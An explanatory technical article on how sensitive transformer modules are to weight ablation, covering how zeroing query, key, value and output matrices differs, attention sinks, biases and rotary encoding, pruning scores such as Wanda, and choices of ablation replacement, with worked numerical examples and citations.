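# How sensitive transformer modules are to weight ablation, by depth and architecture

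## What a transformer consists of and what removing a part can show

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. It computes those probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterward. A small model has about a hundred million weights and a large one has hundreds of billions, but some matter more than others. The most direct way to find out which ones matter is ablation, which means removing part of a trained model and measuring, without retraining, how much worse it predicts. Engineers use ablation to find parts they can delete so that a model costs less to run. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, use it to find the parts that a behaviour depends on.

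Here, a module is any part of a transformer that one can remove on its own: a single weight matrix, an attention head, an attention or MLP sublayer, or a whole layer. The easiest way to see what these parts are is to follow one token through the model.

### From token to prediction

The models discussed here are decoders, in which the computation at each position in the text can use only that position and earlier ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a decoder called Gaperon, which has the same architecture as Meta's Llama models. It has 32 layers and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers.

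That vector starts as the token's embedding, a row that the model looks up in a table, and from then on is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer adds to it twice, first from an attention sublayer and then from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer, which many papers call a feed-forward network.

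A normalisation step before each sublayer puts the stream on a standard scale. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each attention head has four matrices. Here, $x_i$ is the normalised vector of the current token, and $x_j$ is that of any token the head can attend to, including the current one.

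- The query matrix turns the current token's vector into a query, which the head compares with every visible token: $q_i = x_i W_Q$.
- The key matrix turns each visible token's vector into a key, the other side of that comparison: $k_j = x_j W_K$.
- The value matrix extracts from each visible token the content that the head will copy: $v_j = x_j W_V$.
- The output matrix converts the copied mixture back to the width of the stream: $o_i = \left(\sum_j a_{ij} v_j\right) W_O$.

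The weights $a_{ij}$ in the last formula come from the first two. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides it by the square root of the head's width, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. So $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head copies from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies and how that enters the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two questions are completely separable. Heads are often only 64 or 128 numbers wide, and a sublayer runs many of them in parallel and adds their outputs.

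The MLP sublayer processes each token separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives its basic form as $\text{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}}) W_{\text{out}}$. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the token's vector in the stream to a set of numbers called neurons, the non-linear function $g$ acts on each neuron, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the stream. Llama-type models have a third matrix, a gate that scales each neuron's value. The number of neurons, called the hidden width, is usually a few times the width of the stream.

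After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

This describes a dense transformer with softmax attention, but other designs are now also in use. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven high-performing open-weight models as of 22 September 2026 and finds full attention alongside sparse, compressed and recurrent designs, although all eleven keep some means of retrieving individual earlier tokens. The details of closed models are often unknown. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, lists the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5 as undisclosed. Weight ablation requires access to a model's weights, so the evidence on it comes from open models.

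### Why the model still runs when a part is missing

Every sublayer, whether attention or MLP, changes the stream in the same way:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + f(\text{norm}(h))$$

The bare $h$ on the right is the residual connection. Deleting the sublayer leaves $h_{\text{next}} = h$, so the next sublayer still receives a vector of the right size, containing everything that earlier sublayers added except the deleted sublayer's contribution. Without the residual connection, the update would be $h_{\text{next}} = f(h)$, and deleting $f$ would give the next layer an input unlike any it had received in training.

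Applying the update over and over shows what a deletion does. A model with 32 layers has 64 sublayers, so the final vector is a sum of 65 terms:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{64} f_k(\text{norm}(h_{k-1}))$$

Removing sublayer $k$ directly affects the prediction by taking one term out of this sum. It also changes the terms of every later sublayer, because each is computed from a stream that now lacks $f_k$. This indirect effect can be much larger than the direct one, or it can partly cancel it. Normalisation contributes to the indirect effect because it divides by the size of the vector, so removing a large term scales up what remains in the next sublayer's input. With all 64 sublayers deleted, the embedding would still pass straight to the unembedding, and the model would still produce probabilities. Elhage and colleagues show that this direct path can only capture which token tends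 to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Before transformers existed, *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) compared trained image classifiers with and without residual connections by deleting one layer at a time. VGG, an older design with 15 layers and no residual connections, performed at chance whichever layer was deleted. In a residual network with 54 blocks, most single deletions made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where deletion did modest damage.

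They explain this by counting paths. A signal can go through or around each of $n$ blocks, so there are $2^n$ paths from input to output. Deleting a block removes half of these paths, leaving $2^{n-1}$. VGG has only one path, so any deletion breaks it.

The path count is a helpful picture but not a literal description. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, pointed out that the expansion into separate paths is exact only if the blocks are linear functions, and they aren't. A block's output for the sum of two signals is not the sum of its outputs for each signal alone, so deleting a block also changes what the surviving paths contribute. The residual connection guarantees that a signal arrives, but one has to measure whether the prediction is still good. The answer differs a lot from layer to layer, and in many transformers the middle layers tolerate deletion best.

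One design choice affects what a deletion means. In a sequential layer the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it. *First Attentions Last* (2025) gives the whole layer as one formula, here with $h$ for the stream:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \text{Attn}(\text{norm}(h)) + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(h + \text{Attn}(\text{norm}(h))))$$

In a parallel layer both sublayers read the same stream, and the model adds both results at once:

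$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \text{Attn}(\text{norm}(h)) + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(h))$$

Models use the parallel form because it speeds up training. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on an open model that uses it, cites a 15% gain in training throughput in an earlier codebase, with similar loss early in training. Among the models that people ablate most, Pythia is parallel, while GPT-2, Phi and Llama are sequential, according to *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Deleting attention in a Llama layer changes the input to that layer's MLP. In Pythia, the deletion first affects other modules in the next layer, so the same ablation is a slightly different intervention in the two families.

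### Putting a number on the damage

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the negative logarithms (this average is the loss), and take the exponential:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t(\text{actual token})\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the actual tokens of a three-token text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, the same as for a model that always picks at random among four equally likely tokens. If an ablation halves all three probabilities, perplexity doubles to 8. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports a loss of 2.03 for the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B on a standard set of Wikipedia text, which corresponds to a perplexity of 7.6. Perplexity is the exponential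 of the loss, so each extra unit of loss multiplies it by about 2.7, and severe ablations can produce very large values.

Suppose instead that the ablation changes the probabilities from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The model has changed a great deal, but its perplexity is still 4. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others in compressed models. They distinguish capability measures, such as perplexity and accuracy, which show how good a model is, from distance measures, which show how much it differs from the original.

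KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is a distance measure in this sense. It compares the intact model's probabilities $p$ with the ablated model's probabilities $q$ over the whole vocabulary, and then averages over positions:

$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_t(v) \ln \frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

It is measured in nats and is zero when the two models agree exactly. Top-1 agreement, a coarser measure, is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. If they do so at 90 of 100 positions, top-1 agreement is 90% and the flip rate, which is the remainder, is 10%.

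These measures can rank the harm from two ablations differently. In an invented example, three words could follow "She poured the coffee into the", and the actual next word is "cup".

| | cup | mug | sink | Perplexity on "cup" | KL from intact | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.67 | 0 | – |
| Ablation A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.09 | no |
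| Ablation B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.11 | 0.36 | yes |

Ablation B changes the output distribution four times as much as ablation A, measured by KL divergence, but it doesn't change the most likely token and improves perplexity.

Over many positions, the flip rate rises with KL, but not in proportion. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 altered copies of 19 open models, some of them with pruned weights or missing layers. For one model on one kind of text, the flip rate grew roughly as the square root of KL while KL was below about 0.25 nats. This is because a small disturbance shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to its size, while KL grows with the square of the disturbance's size. The ratio of the flip rate to the square root of KL varied about fourfold across models and texts, from 0.130 to 0.565.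 By those figures, a KL of 0.04 nats would mean that about 3% of first choices change in one setting and about 11% in another, which makes KL values from different models hard to compare.

### Sensitivity, and what one may conclude from it

Sensitivity is the loss of performance that a stated removal causes, on a stated measure. For a measure $M$ on which higher is worse, such as perplexity:

$$S = M(\text{model without the module}) - M(\text{intact model})$$

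The second term is zero for KL and the flip rate. Some authors report a ratio of perplexities instead of a difference. A sensitivity profile lists the sensitivities of comparable modules by layer or by type. For example, the profile of a model's 32 attention sublayers has 32 values, each from a separate run with only that sublayer removed.

Comparing ablation results requires knowing exactly what each ablation removed. Borobia and colleagues studied two hybrid models, which combine softmax attention with another mechanism for moving information between tokens. In one model, their ablation skipped an entire layer, including the MLP. In the other, it disabled one of two parallel paths and left the MLP running. They warn against comparing the sizes of the two effects as though the interventions were identical.

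An ablation is strong evidence on the specific question it tests, because it is an experiment and not a correlation that some third factor might explain. Ferrando and colleagues describe the model as a causal graph. The experimenter sets the output of a single component to a chosen value, such as zero or its average over other texts, recomputes everything downstream, and compares the predictions. If perplexity on a set of texts rises from 8 to 80, then this trained model depends on that component to predict those texts.

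The size of the effect does not show what the component computes. A module with a large effect might supply a fact or a grammatical cue, or it might only keep the residual stream in the range that later layers have learned to handle, so that removing it disrupts their computation. If the effect is small, the module may not have been needed for the texts tested, or later modules may have changed their output to compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Ferrando and colleagues list such compensation among the reasons it is hard to infer a component's role from interventions.

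An ablation also doesn't show how a model would perform if it had been trained without the part. In *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, He and Hofmann (2023) trained 18-layer decoders on computer code with the value and output matrices fixed to the identity, so that heads passed on token vectors without transforming them. This removed half the parameters of the attention sublayer. With some other changes, including attention that favours each token's own position at the start of training, these models learned as fast per training step as standard ones. Setting the same two matrices to zero in a trained standard model would erase all the output of its attention heads, and its other weights were trained with that output present. A model trained without a module can learn to do the module's work in other parts, which an ablated model has no chance to do. High sensitivity to ablation therefore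 doesn't show that the architecture needs the module, and testing that requires training a second model without it.

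## Choosing which weights to zero, and what each choice does

Setting an attention head's value matrix to zero removes the head's output. If only its query matrix is set to zero, the head still writes to the residual stream, but its output becomes an average over every token it can attend to. For some heads, that average does more damage than having no output, so a sensitivity figure means little unless the reader knows which matrix the experimenter zeroed.

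### Zeroing a whole matrix

If we ignore biases for now, a head outputs $o_i = \left(\sum_j a_{ij} v_j\right) W_O$. Softmax computes the attention weights $a_{ij}$ from the query-key dot products divided by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the head's width.

Zeroing either $W_V$ or $W_O$ makes the head add nothing to the residual stream. If $W_V$ is zero, every value $v_j$ is zero, and so is their weighted sum. If $W_O$ is zero, the sum is unchanged but is multiplied by zero before it reaches the stream.

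If $W_Q$ is zero, every query is the zero vector and every score is zero. Softmax gives $n$ equal scores a weight of $1/n$ each, so the head writes the plain average of the $n$ visible values:

$$o_i = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} v_j\right) W_O$$

In a model without biases, zeroing all of $W_K$ in a layer makes the attention scores zero, just as zeroing all of $W_Q$ does, so the two ablations give exactly the same output. Zeroing all of $W_V$ likewise causes the same damage as zeroing all of $W_O$. These equalities provide a check on ablation code. They also mean that measured rankings of the four matrices can only separate the $W_Q$ and $W_K$ pair from the $W_V$ and $W_O$ pair.

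Zeroing any one of an MLP's weight matrices, including the gate, makes the sublayer output zero, because the usual non-linear functions return zero for a zero input.

Two hypothetical attention heads show how much the choice of weights matters. Each head can attend to four tokens, each value vector is a single number, and $W_O$ equals one.

| | Scores | Values | Intact output | $W_Q$ or $W_K$ zeroed | $W_V$ or $W_O$ zeroed |
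|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working head | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 7.11 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Idling head | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 4, 4) | 0.08 | 3.0 | 0 |

In the working head, the first token gets an attention weight of $e^2/(e^2+3) = 0.711$. It is the only token that carries content, so the output is 7.11. Equal attention weights reduce the output to 2.5 and deletion reduces it to 0, so deletion causes the larger change (7.11 versus 4.61).

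In the idling head, the first token gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+3) = 0.98$ and contributes nothing. The other three tokens share the remaining 2%, so the head writes almost nothing. Deleting the head changes its output by 0.08. Zeroing $W_Q$ changes the output by 2.92, about 37 times as much, because the head then writes content it had previously suppressed. The effect on the prediction has to be measured separately, but later layers learned to work without that content.

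Zeroing $W_Q$ can have different effects on short prompts and long documents. It changes nothing at the first token, which can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is one whatever the scores are. With 1,000 visible tokens whose values are unrelated and centred on zero, the average is only about 3% of the size of a typical value, because it shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of tokens. Averaging does not shrink any component that the values share.

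Some researchers make the attention weights uniform directly, without changing the matrices. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) calls this uniform ablation and applies it to a small model that learns to fill in missing entries of a matrix. Early in training, the model only copied the entries it could see. Ablating every head at that stage left the error on the missing entries unchanged at 0.2236, which supports the view that attention was not yet contributing. The paper gives the uniform weight as $1/n^2$, whereas zeroing $W_Q$ gives $1/n$. Taken literally, this makes each head's output $n$ times smaller than zeroing $W_Q$ would, which is closer to deleting the head.

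### Heads that idle on the first token

Many trained transformers have heads like the idling one, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head can't attend to nothing, but it can add almost nothing to its output by attending to a token whose value vector is near zero.

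*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax models need an attention sink to solve one simple task. When a trigger token appears, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens, excluding the start token. At every other position it must output zero. Any single-layer softmax model that does this with vanishing error must put nearly all its attention on the start token at every non-trigger position. The proof is by contradiction. If some attention stayed on ordinary tokens, the value matrix would have to map those tokens to zero to keep the output at zero, and the head could then not output their average when the trigger appeared. The result is weaker for models with several layers, where a sink must appear in at least one layer, at some position.

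How small must the sink's value be? Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, give a bound. Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, its output is no larger than $\delta$, and no value is larger than $V_{\max}$. Then the sink's value $v_s$ satisfies

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

This is because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a large contribution from the sink. For the idling head above, $\epsilon$ is 0.02, $\delta$ is 0.08 and $V_{\max}$ is 4, so the sink's value could be at most 0.16. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) collects evidence that sink tokens have much smaller values than other tokens in trained language and vision models, including Llama and OLMo.

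With the sink's value near zero, attention to it works like a volume control. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) writes the head's output, before $W_O$, as

$$\sum_j a_{ij} v_j \approx (1 - a_{i1}) \sum_{j>1} \tilde{a}_{ij} v_j$$

where $a_{i1}$ is the weight on the first token and the $\tilde{a}_{ij}$ are the weights on the others, rescaled to sum to one. In the idling head, the factor in front is 0.02 and the average behind it is 4, which gives 0.08. Zeroing $W_Q$ fixes the factor at $1 - 1/n$: 0.75 for four tokens and 0.999 for a thousand. The head then runs at nearly full volume everywhere.

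Fesser and colleagues tested something close to this in trained vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens. They changed either the value of a sink or the attention it receives, and measured the effect on the final representations of the patches. For idling sinks, setting the value to zero had little effect on these representations, but giving the sink an ordinary value or removing the attention to it disrupted them. This matches the pattern expected from the second example. However, when a sink is removed, the head's remaining scores determine how the attention is redistributed, whereas zeroing $W_Q$ makes it uniform. These models also let each token attend in both directions, unlike a language-model decoder.

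An experimenter can't tell from an attention map alone which ablation will be worse. Both invented heads attend mainly to the first token, at 71% and 98%, but one of them is copying something. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in the large vision model DINOv2-G. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had values less than a fifth of the usual size, and the heads did almost nothing. In deeper layers, sinks had values of ordinary size, and the heads added roughly the same vector to every patch. Zeroing $W_V$ in one of these deeper heads removes that contribution, so the size of the sink's value is a better guide than the attention map.

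A single head can switch between the two cases. Ran-Milo reproduces an example from *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to many tokens in code but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia text. On Wikipedia text, deleting that head should do little, and zeroing its $W_Q$ should do more. On code, deleting the head should matter too. A head in Gemma 7B switches similarly within a single text, responding to apostrophes and otherwise attending to the start token.

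A head with a zeroed query matrix averages its values because of softmax. Ran-Milo also shows that attention with ReLU, a function that replaces negative scores with zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, can solve the trigger task without any sink. In such a head, zero scores give zero weights, so zeroing $W_Q$ would silence it just as zeroing $W_V$ does. A milder change, softmax-1, adds one to the denominator of softmax. *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports that it reduces attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%, but it doesn't make zeroing $W_Q$ safe. With softmax-1, a head can output almost nothing by giving every token a score of −5. If the values are (0, 4, 4, 4), it outputs 0.08. Zeroing $W_Q$ raises all the scores to zero, so each weight becomes 1/5 and the output rises to 2.4.

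### Biases, position encoding and shared keys

So far we have assumed that zeroing a matrix makes its output a zero vector. This isn't true of some models, which can be identified from their released configurations and code. Five commonly studied open models differ as follows.

| Model | Biases on queries, keys and values | Position encoding | Query-key normalisation | Query heads | Key-value heads |
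|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | yes | learned vectors, added to the embeddings | no | 12 | 12 |
| Pythia-410M | yes | rotary, on a quarter of each head's width | no | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | no | rotary | no | 32 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | rotary | no | 28 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | rotary | yes | 32 | 8 |

A bias is a learned vector that the model adds after multiplying by the matrix, so a query becomes $q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q$. With biases, zeroing $W_Q$ and zeroing $W_K$ are no longer equivalent. Zeroing only $W_Q$ gives every position the same query, $b_Q$, so a token gets the same score from every position. If the first token's key matches $b_Q$ well, a head that idles by attending to that token could continue to do so. Zeroing only $W_K$ gives every token the same key, $b_K$, so all scores for a given query are equal and the head averages the values uniformly, as it would without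 biases. Zeroing only $W_V$ makes the head write the constant vector $b_V W_O$, because the attention weights sum to one. To silence the head, one must zero $b_V$ as well, or zero the head's part of $W_O$.

Rotary position encoding rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens. Rotating a zero vector leaves it at zero, so in Llama 3 zeroing $W_Q$ or $W_K$ still produces the plain average. In Qwen2.5, which has both rotary encoding and biases, zeroing $W_K$ leaves a copy of $b_K$ at each position, rotated by a different angle. The head then gives more weight to tokens at some distances than at others, whatever the text contains.

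Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads in Pythia models that help tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They set both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ of chosen heads to zero. If the biases stay, these heads too attend according to distance and not uniformly. In a second intervention, Rivière and Trott restored the values the two matrices had after the first training step. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in human relatedness judgements that the model's representations explain. In Pythia-14M, the smallest model, zeroing the chosen heads reduced $R^2$ by 21 percentage points more, as a share of its intact value, than zeroing control heads in the same layer. Restoring the step-1 weights was more harmful, with a difference of 33 points. In Pythia-410M, which has 16 times as many heads, the drops in $R^2$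 were about 30 times smaller.

Query-key normalisation rescales each query and key to a standard size before the dot product. An exact zero stays zero, because zero divided by any positive number is zero, but a small nonzero query is scaled up to the standard size. This affects the scaling interventions described below.

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head, which saves memory when the model generates text. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each key-value head. Zeroing one query head's part of $W_Q$ makes that head average the value vectors uniformly. Zeroing a key head does this to all four query heads that share it, and zeroing a value head silences all four. Each query head still has its own part of $W_O$, so zeroing that part silences only that head.

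Sharing also distorts per-weight comparisons. In a layer of Llama 3 8B, $W_Q$ has 16.8 million weights and $W_K$ has 4.2 million. Zeroing either one gives the same output, so the key matrix appears four times as sensitive per weight only because it is smaller.

### Removing part of a matrix

Some studies remove single columns. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, treat each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron and look for the ones that matter for particular languages. Let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, one token per row, let $S$ be the matrix of scores and $A = \text{softmax}(S)$. Zeroing column $k$ of $W_Q$ zeroes column $k$ of $Q$, which removes one term from every score:

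$$\Delta S = \frac{Q_{:,k}\, K_{:,k}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The new attention weights are $A' = \text{softmax}(S - \Delta S)$, and the size of $(A - A')V$ measures the effect on the head's output. Zeroing column $k$ of $W_K$ removes the same term, $\Delta S$. The effect of zeroing column $k$ of $W_V$ is easier to calculate because the attention weights don't change and the head's output only loses $A V_{:,k}$.

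Zeroing one column of $W_Q$ can concentrate a head's attention on the wrong token, whereas zeroing the whole matrix makes the attention uniform. For example, with a query of (2, 1) and two tokens with keys (3, 0) and (0, 4), the scores are 6 and 4 (ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d}$), so the first token gets 88% of the attention. Zeroing the first column of $W_Q$ changes the query to (0, 1) and the scores to 0 and 4, so the second token gets 98%.

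The formula also omits rotary encoding, which all 20 models that Chen and colleagues tested use. Rotation mixes the columns in pairs, so removing a query column affects the products with two key columns, by amounts that depend on the distance between tokens. The equality between $W_Q$ and $W_K$ then no longer holds exactly.

Columns of a shared key matrix have more influence than columns of $W_Q$ because each one serves several query heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, each key or value column serves seven query heads, so removing it can change the outputs of all seven. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same definition of a neuron to compare a mathematics model with a vision-language model, both built on Qwen2.5-7B. The neurons that were important in both models lay mostly in the key matrices, followed by the value matrices. This sharing of columns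 across heads may account for some of that concentration, and a comparison with a model that doesn't share keys would test it.

Another approach is to multiply the weights by a small factor, as *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) does to a head's $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The choice of matrix matters as much here as it does with zeros. Multiplying only $W_Q$ of the idling head by 0.1 turns its scores into (0.5, 0, 0, 0) and raises its output from 0.08 to 2.58, most of the way to the average of 3.0. Multiplying $W_V$ by 0.1 as well brings the output back to 0.26. A small enough factor on all four matrices both evens out the head's attention and brings its output close to zero, though the method's name, undifferentiated attention, describes only the first effect.

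Shared key-value heads and query-key normalisation, both found in recent models, complicate scaling. Yang and colleagues write the method with a separate key and value block for every head, but in one of their models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 28 query heads share 4 key-value heads, so scaling one head's key or value block also changes six other heads. Query-key normalisation, which Qwen3 has, can almost entirely undo the scaling of $W_Q$ or $W_K$. It divides a query by $\sqrt{m + \epsilon}$, where $m$ is the mean square of the query's entries and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, $10^{-6}$ in Qwen3. For a query with entries of typical size 1, scaling by 0.01 leaves the normalised query at 99.5% of its original size, and scaling by $10^{-5}$ leaves it at 1%. Zeroing the matrix makes the query zero, which normalisation cannot undo.

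Pruning removes individual weights scattered across a matrix, usually to make the model cheaper to run. It needs a score that says which weights to remove first. Magnitude pruning uses the absolute size of the weight, $|W_{jm}|$, where $j$ is the input that the weight multiplies and $m$ the output to which it contributes. The Wanda score multiplies that by the size of the input:

$$\text{score}_{jm} = |W_{jm}| \cdot \|X_j\|$$

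Here $\|X_j\|$ is the square root of the sum of input $j$'s squared values over a set of sample texts. Wanda compares only weights that contribute to the same output, so every output loses the same share of its weights.

Suppose an output depends on a weight of 0.5 that multiplies an input of typical size 1, and a weight of 0.1 that multiplies an input of typical size 10. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1 weight, which contributes 1.0 to the output. Wanda compares contributions, so it removes the 0.5 weight, which contributes only 0.5, and makes half the error. For a single weight, the Wanda score is exactly the change in the output, measured as the root of the summed squares over the sample texts. For several weights it is an approximation, because their errors can add up or cancel when the inputs are correlated.

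Neither score reflects what happens after the matrix is applied. For $W_Q$ and $W_K$, that includes softmax, where a small change can move attention from one token to another. The inputs to $W_O$ are the heads' outputs, which are close to zero for an idling head, so Wanda tends to remove that head's part of $W_O$ first. This is reasonable if the head always idles, but if the sample texts came from Wikipedia, the weights of the Llama 2-7B head that works on code would also get low scores.

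### The same model with different weights

A head's attention scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, and its output depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through $W_V W_O$. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, state that for any invertible matrix $D$ of the head's width, replacing $W_Q$ by $W_Q D$ and $W_K$ by $W_K (D^{\top})^{-1}$ leaves the head's output unchanged. For example, multiplying $W_Q$ by 10 and dividing $W_K$ by 10 does not change the model's predictions, but pruning the smallest weights of both matrices together would then remove mostly weights from $W_K$.

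The effect of rotations is less obvious. Suppose the weights in $W_Q$ that multiply one input are 1.0 and 0.1, in two columns. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1. Rotating these two columns and the matching columns of $W_K$ by 45 degrees turns the weights into 0.64 and 0.78 without changing any attention score. Pruning now removes the 0.64, and if the keys are equally large in both directions, the scores change by about six times as much as they would have before the rotation. The same pruning rule can therefore damage two models differently even if they behave identically on every text.

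Whole-matrix zeroing doesn't have this problem, since a zero matrix times $D$ is still zero. Rescaling also doesn't change which weights Wanda removes. If column $k$ of $W_V$ grows tenfold and the matching row of $W_O$ shrinks tenfold, the inputs to that row grow tenfold, so the scores in $W_O$ stay the same. In $W_V$, all the weights for one output grow together, so their order doesn't change. But rotation changes which weights both Wanda and magnitude pruning remove, and it changes what removing column $k$ does. The neurons that Chen and colleagues and Cui and colleagues count in attention matrices therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. MLP neurons don't depend on that choice, because a non-linear function acts on each of them separately.

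Real models narrow the choice somewhat. Rotary encoding allows rotation and rescaling only within each pair of columns in $W_Q$ and $W_K$, but it does not restrict $W_V$ and $W_O$. Karbevski and Mijoski point out that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, biases the model towards a particular version. However, the penalty depends on the sum of squared weights, which rotation does not change, so weight decay can determine the scale of the matrices but not their orientation.

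Karbevski and Mijoski go further and prove that, under certain assumptions, the query matrix can be absorbed into the other weights altogether. A layer's attention uses its input $X$ only through $XW_Q$, $XW_K$ and $XW_V$. Suppose $W_Q$ is square and invertible, and the stream carried $XW_Q$ in place of $X$. The layer would produce the same result with these substitutions:

$$W_Q \to I, \qquad W_K \to W_Q^{-1} W_K, \qquad W_V \to W_Q^{-1} W_V$$

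The embeddings and the other layers must then be converted to the new coordinates by multiplying their matrices by $W_Q$ or its inverse in the right places. This can remove the query matrix of any one layer in a transformer that has no normalisation and has separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

Removing it from every layer is harder. Each layer would need its own coordinates, but the residual connection around the MLP carries the stream through unchanged, so the coordinates going in must equal those coming out. The proof covers all layers only if the model has no residual connection around its MLPs, or if all layers share the same weights. Normalisation is another obstacle, because a general change of coordinates alters a vector's size and therefore the number the model divides by. No model in the table above meets these conditions. Karbevski and Mijoski say that the argument extends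 to rotary encoding, grouped-query attention and query-key normalisation, but the theorems assume no normalisation.

To test the result more widely, they trained small GPT-style models that do have normalisation and all the usual residual connections, with $W_Q$ fixed to the identity in every layer. One such model with 117 million parameters reached a validation loss of 2.944, the same as a standard model with 124 million. Standard models that they shrank to about 117 million parameters in other ways reached 2.955 and 2.956. These differences are small, and each figure comes from one training run. The model without query weights also had a peak learning rate roughly 2.7 times higher, chosen by a search, while the standard models kept the usual rate. Karbevski and Mijoski name larger models and repeated runs as the next steps.

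A matrix that is redundant in this sense is still not safe to zero. The construction replaces $W_Q$ with the identity and rewrites the other weights to match, which gives an equivalent model without query weights. Ablation zeros $W_Q$ without changing the other weights, so the head averages over every visible token.

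## Choosing the replacement, the measure and the controls

Pruning sets weights to zero, so an engineer who wants to know how much pruning a model will degrade its performance has to test with zeros. A researcher who wants to know how much a model relies on a module can choose other replacements for the module's output. The replacement is added to the residual stream, so it becomes part of the input to every later layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model.

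### Four replacements

- Zero ablation writes the zero vector.
- Mean ablation writes the module's average output over a reference set of texts.
- Resample ablation writes the output that the same module gave on another input. Some papers call this a swap or an interchange.
- Optimal ablation writes whichever constant vector does the least damage.

Suppose a head writes 5 along one direction of the residual stream at every token of every text. A later neuron reads that direction, which also carries useful content $x$ from elsewhere, and has a bias of −5 that cancels the constant. The neuron outputs $\text{ReLU}(x + 5 - 5) = \text{ReLU}(x)$, so on three tokens where $x$ is 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5, it outputs 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If we zero the head, the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 5)$ and outputs 0 on all three tokens, so the model loses $x$ even though the head never carried it. Mean and resample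 ablation both replace the head's output with the same 5, so they change nothing, and optimal ablation can't do worse.

The damage from zeroing is real, because the later neuron does need the 5, but a fixed bias could supply it just as well.

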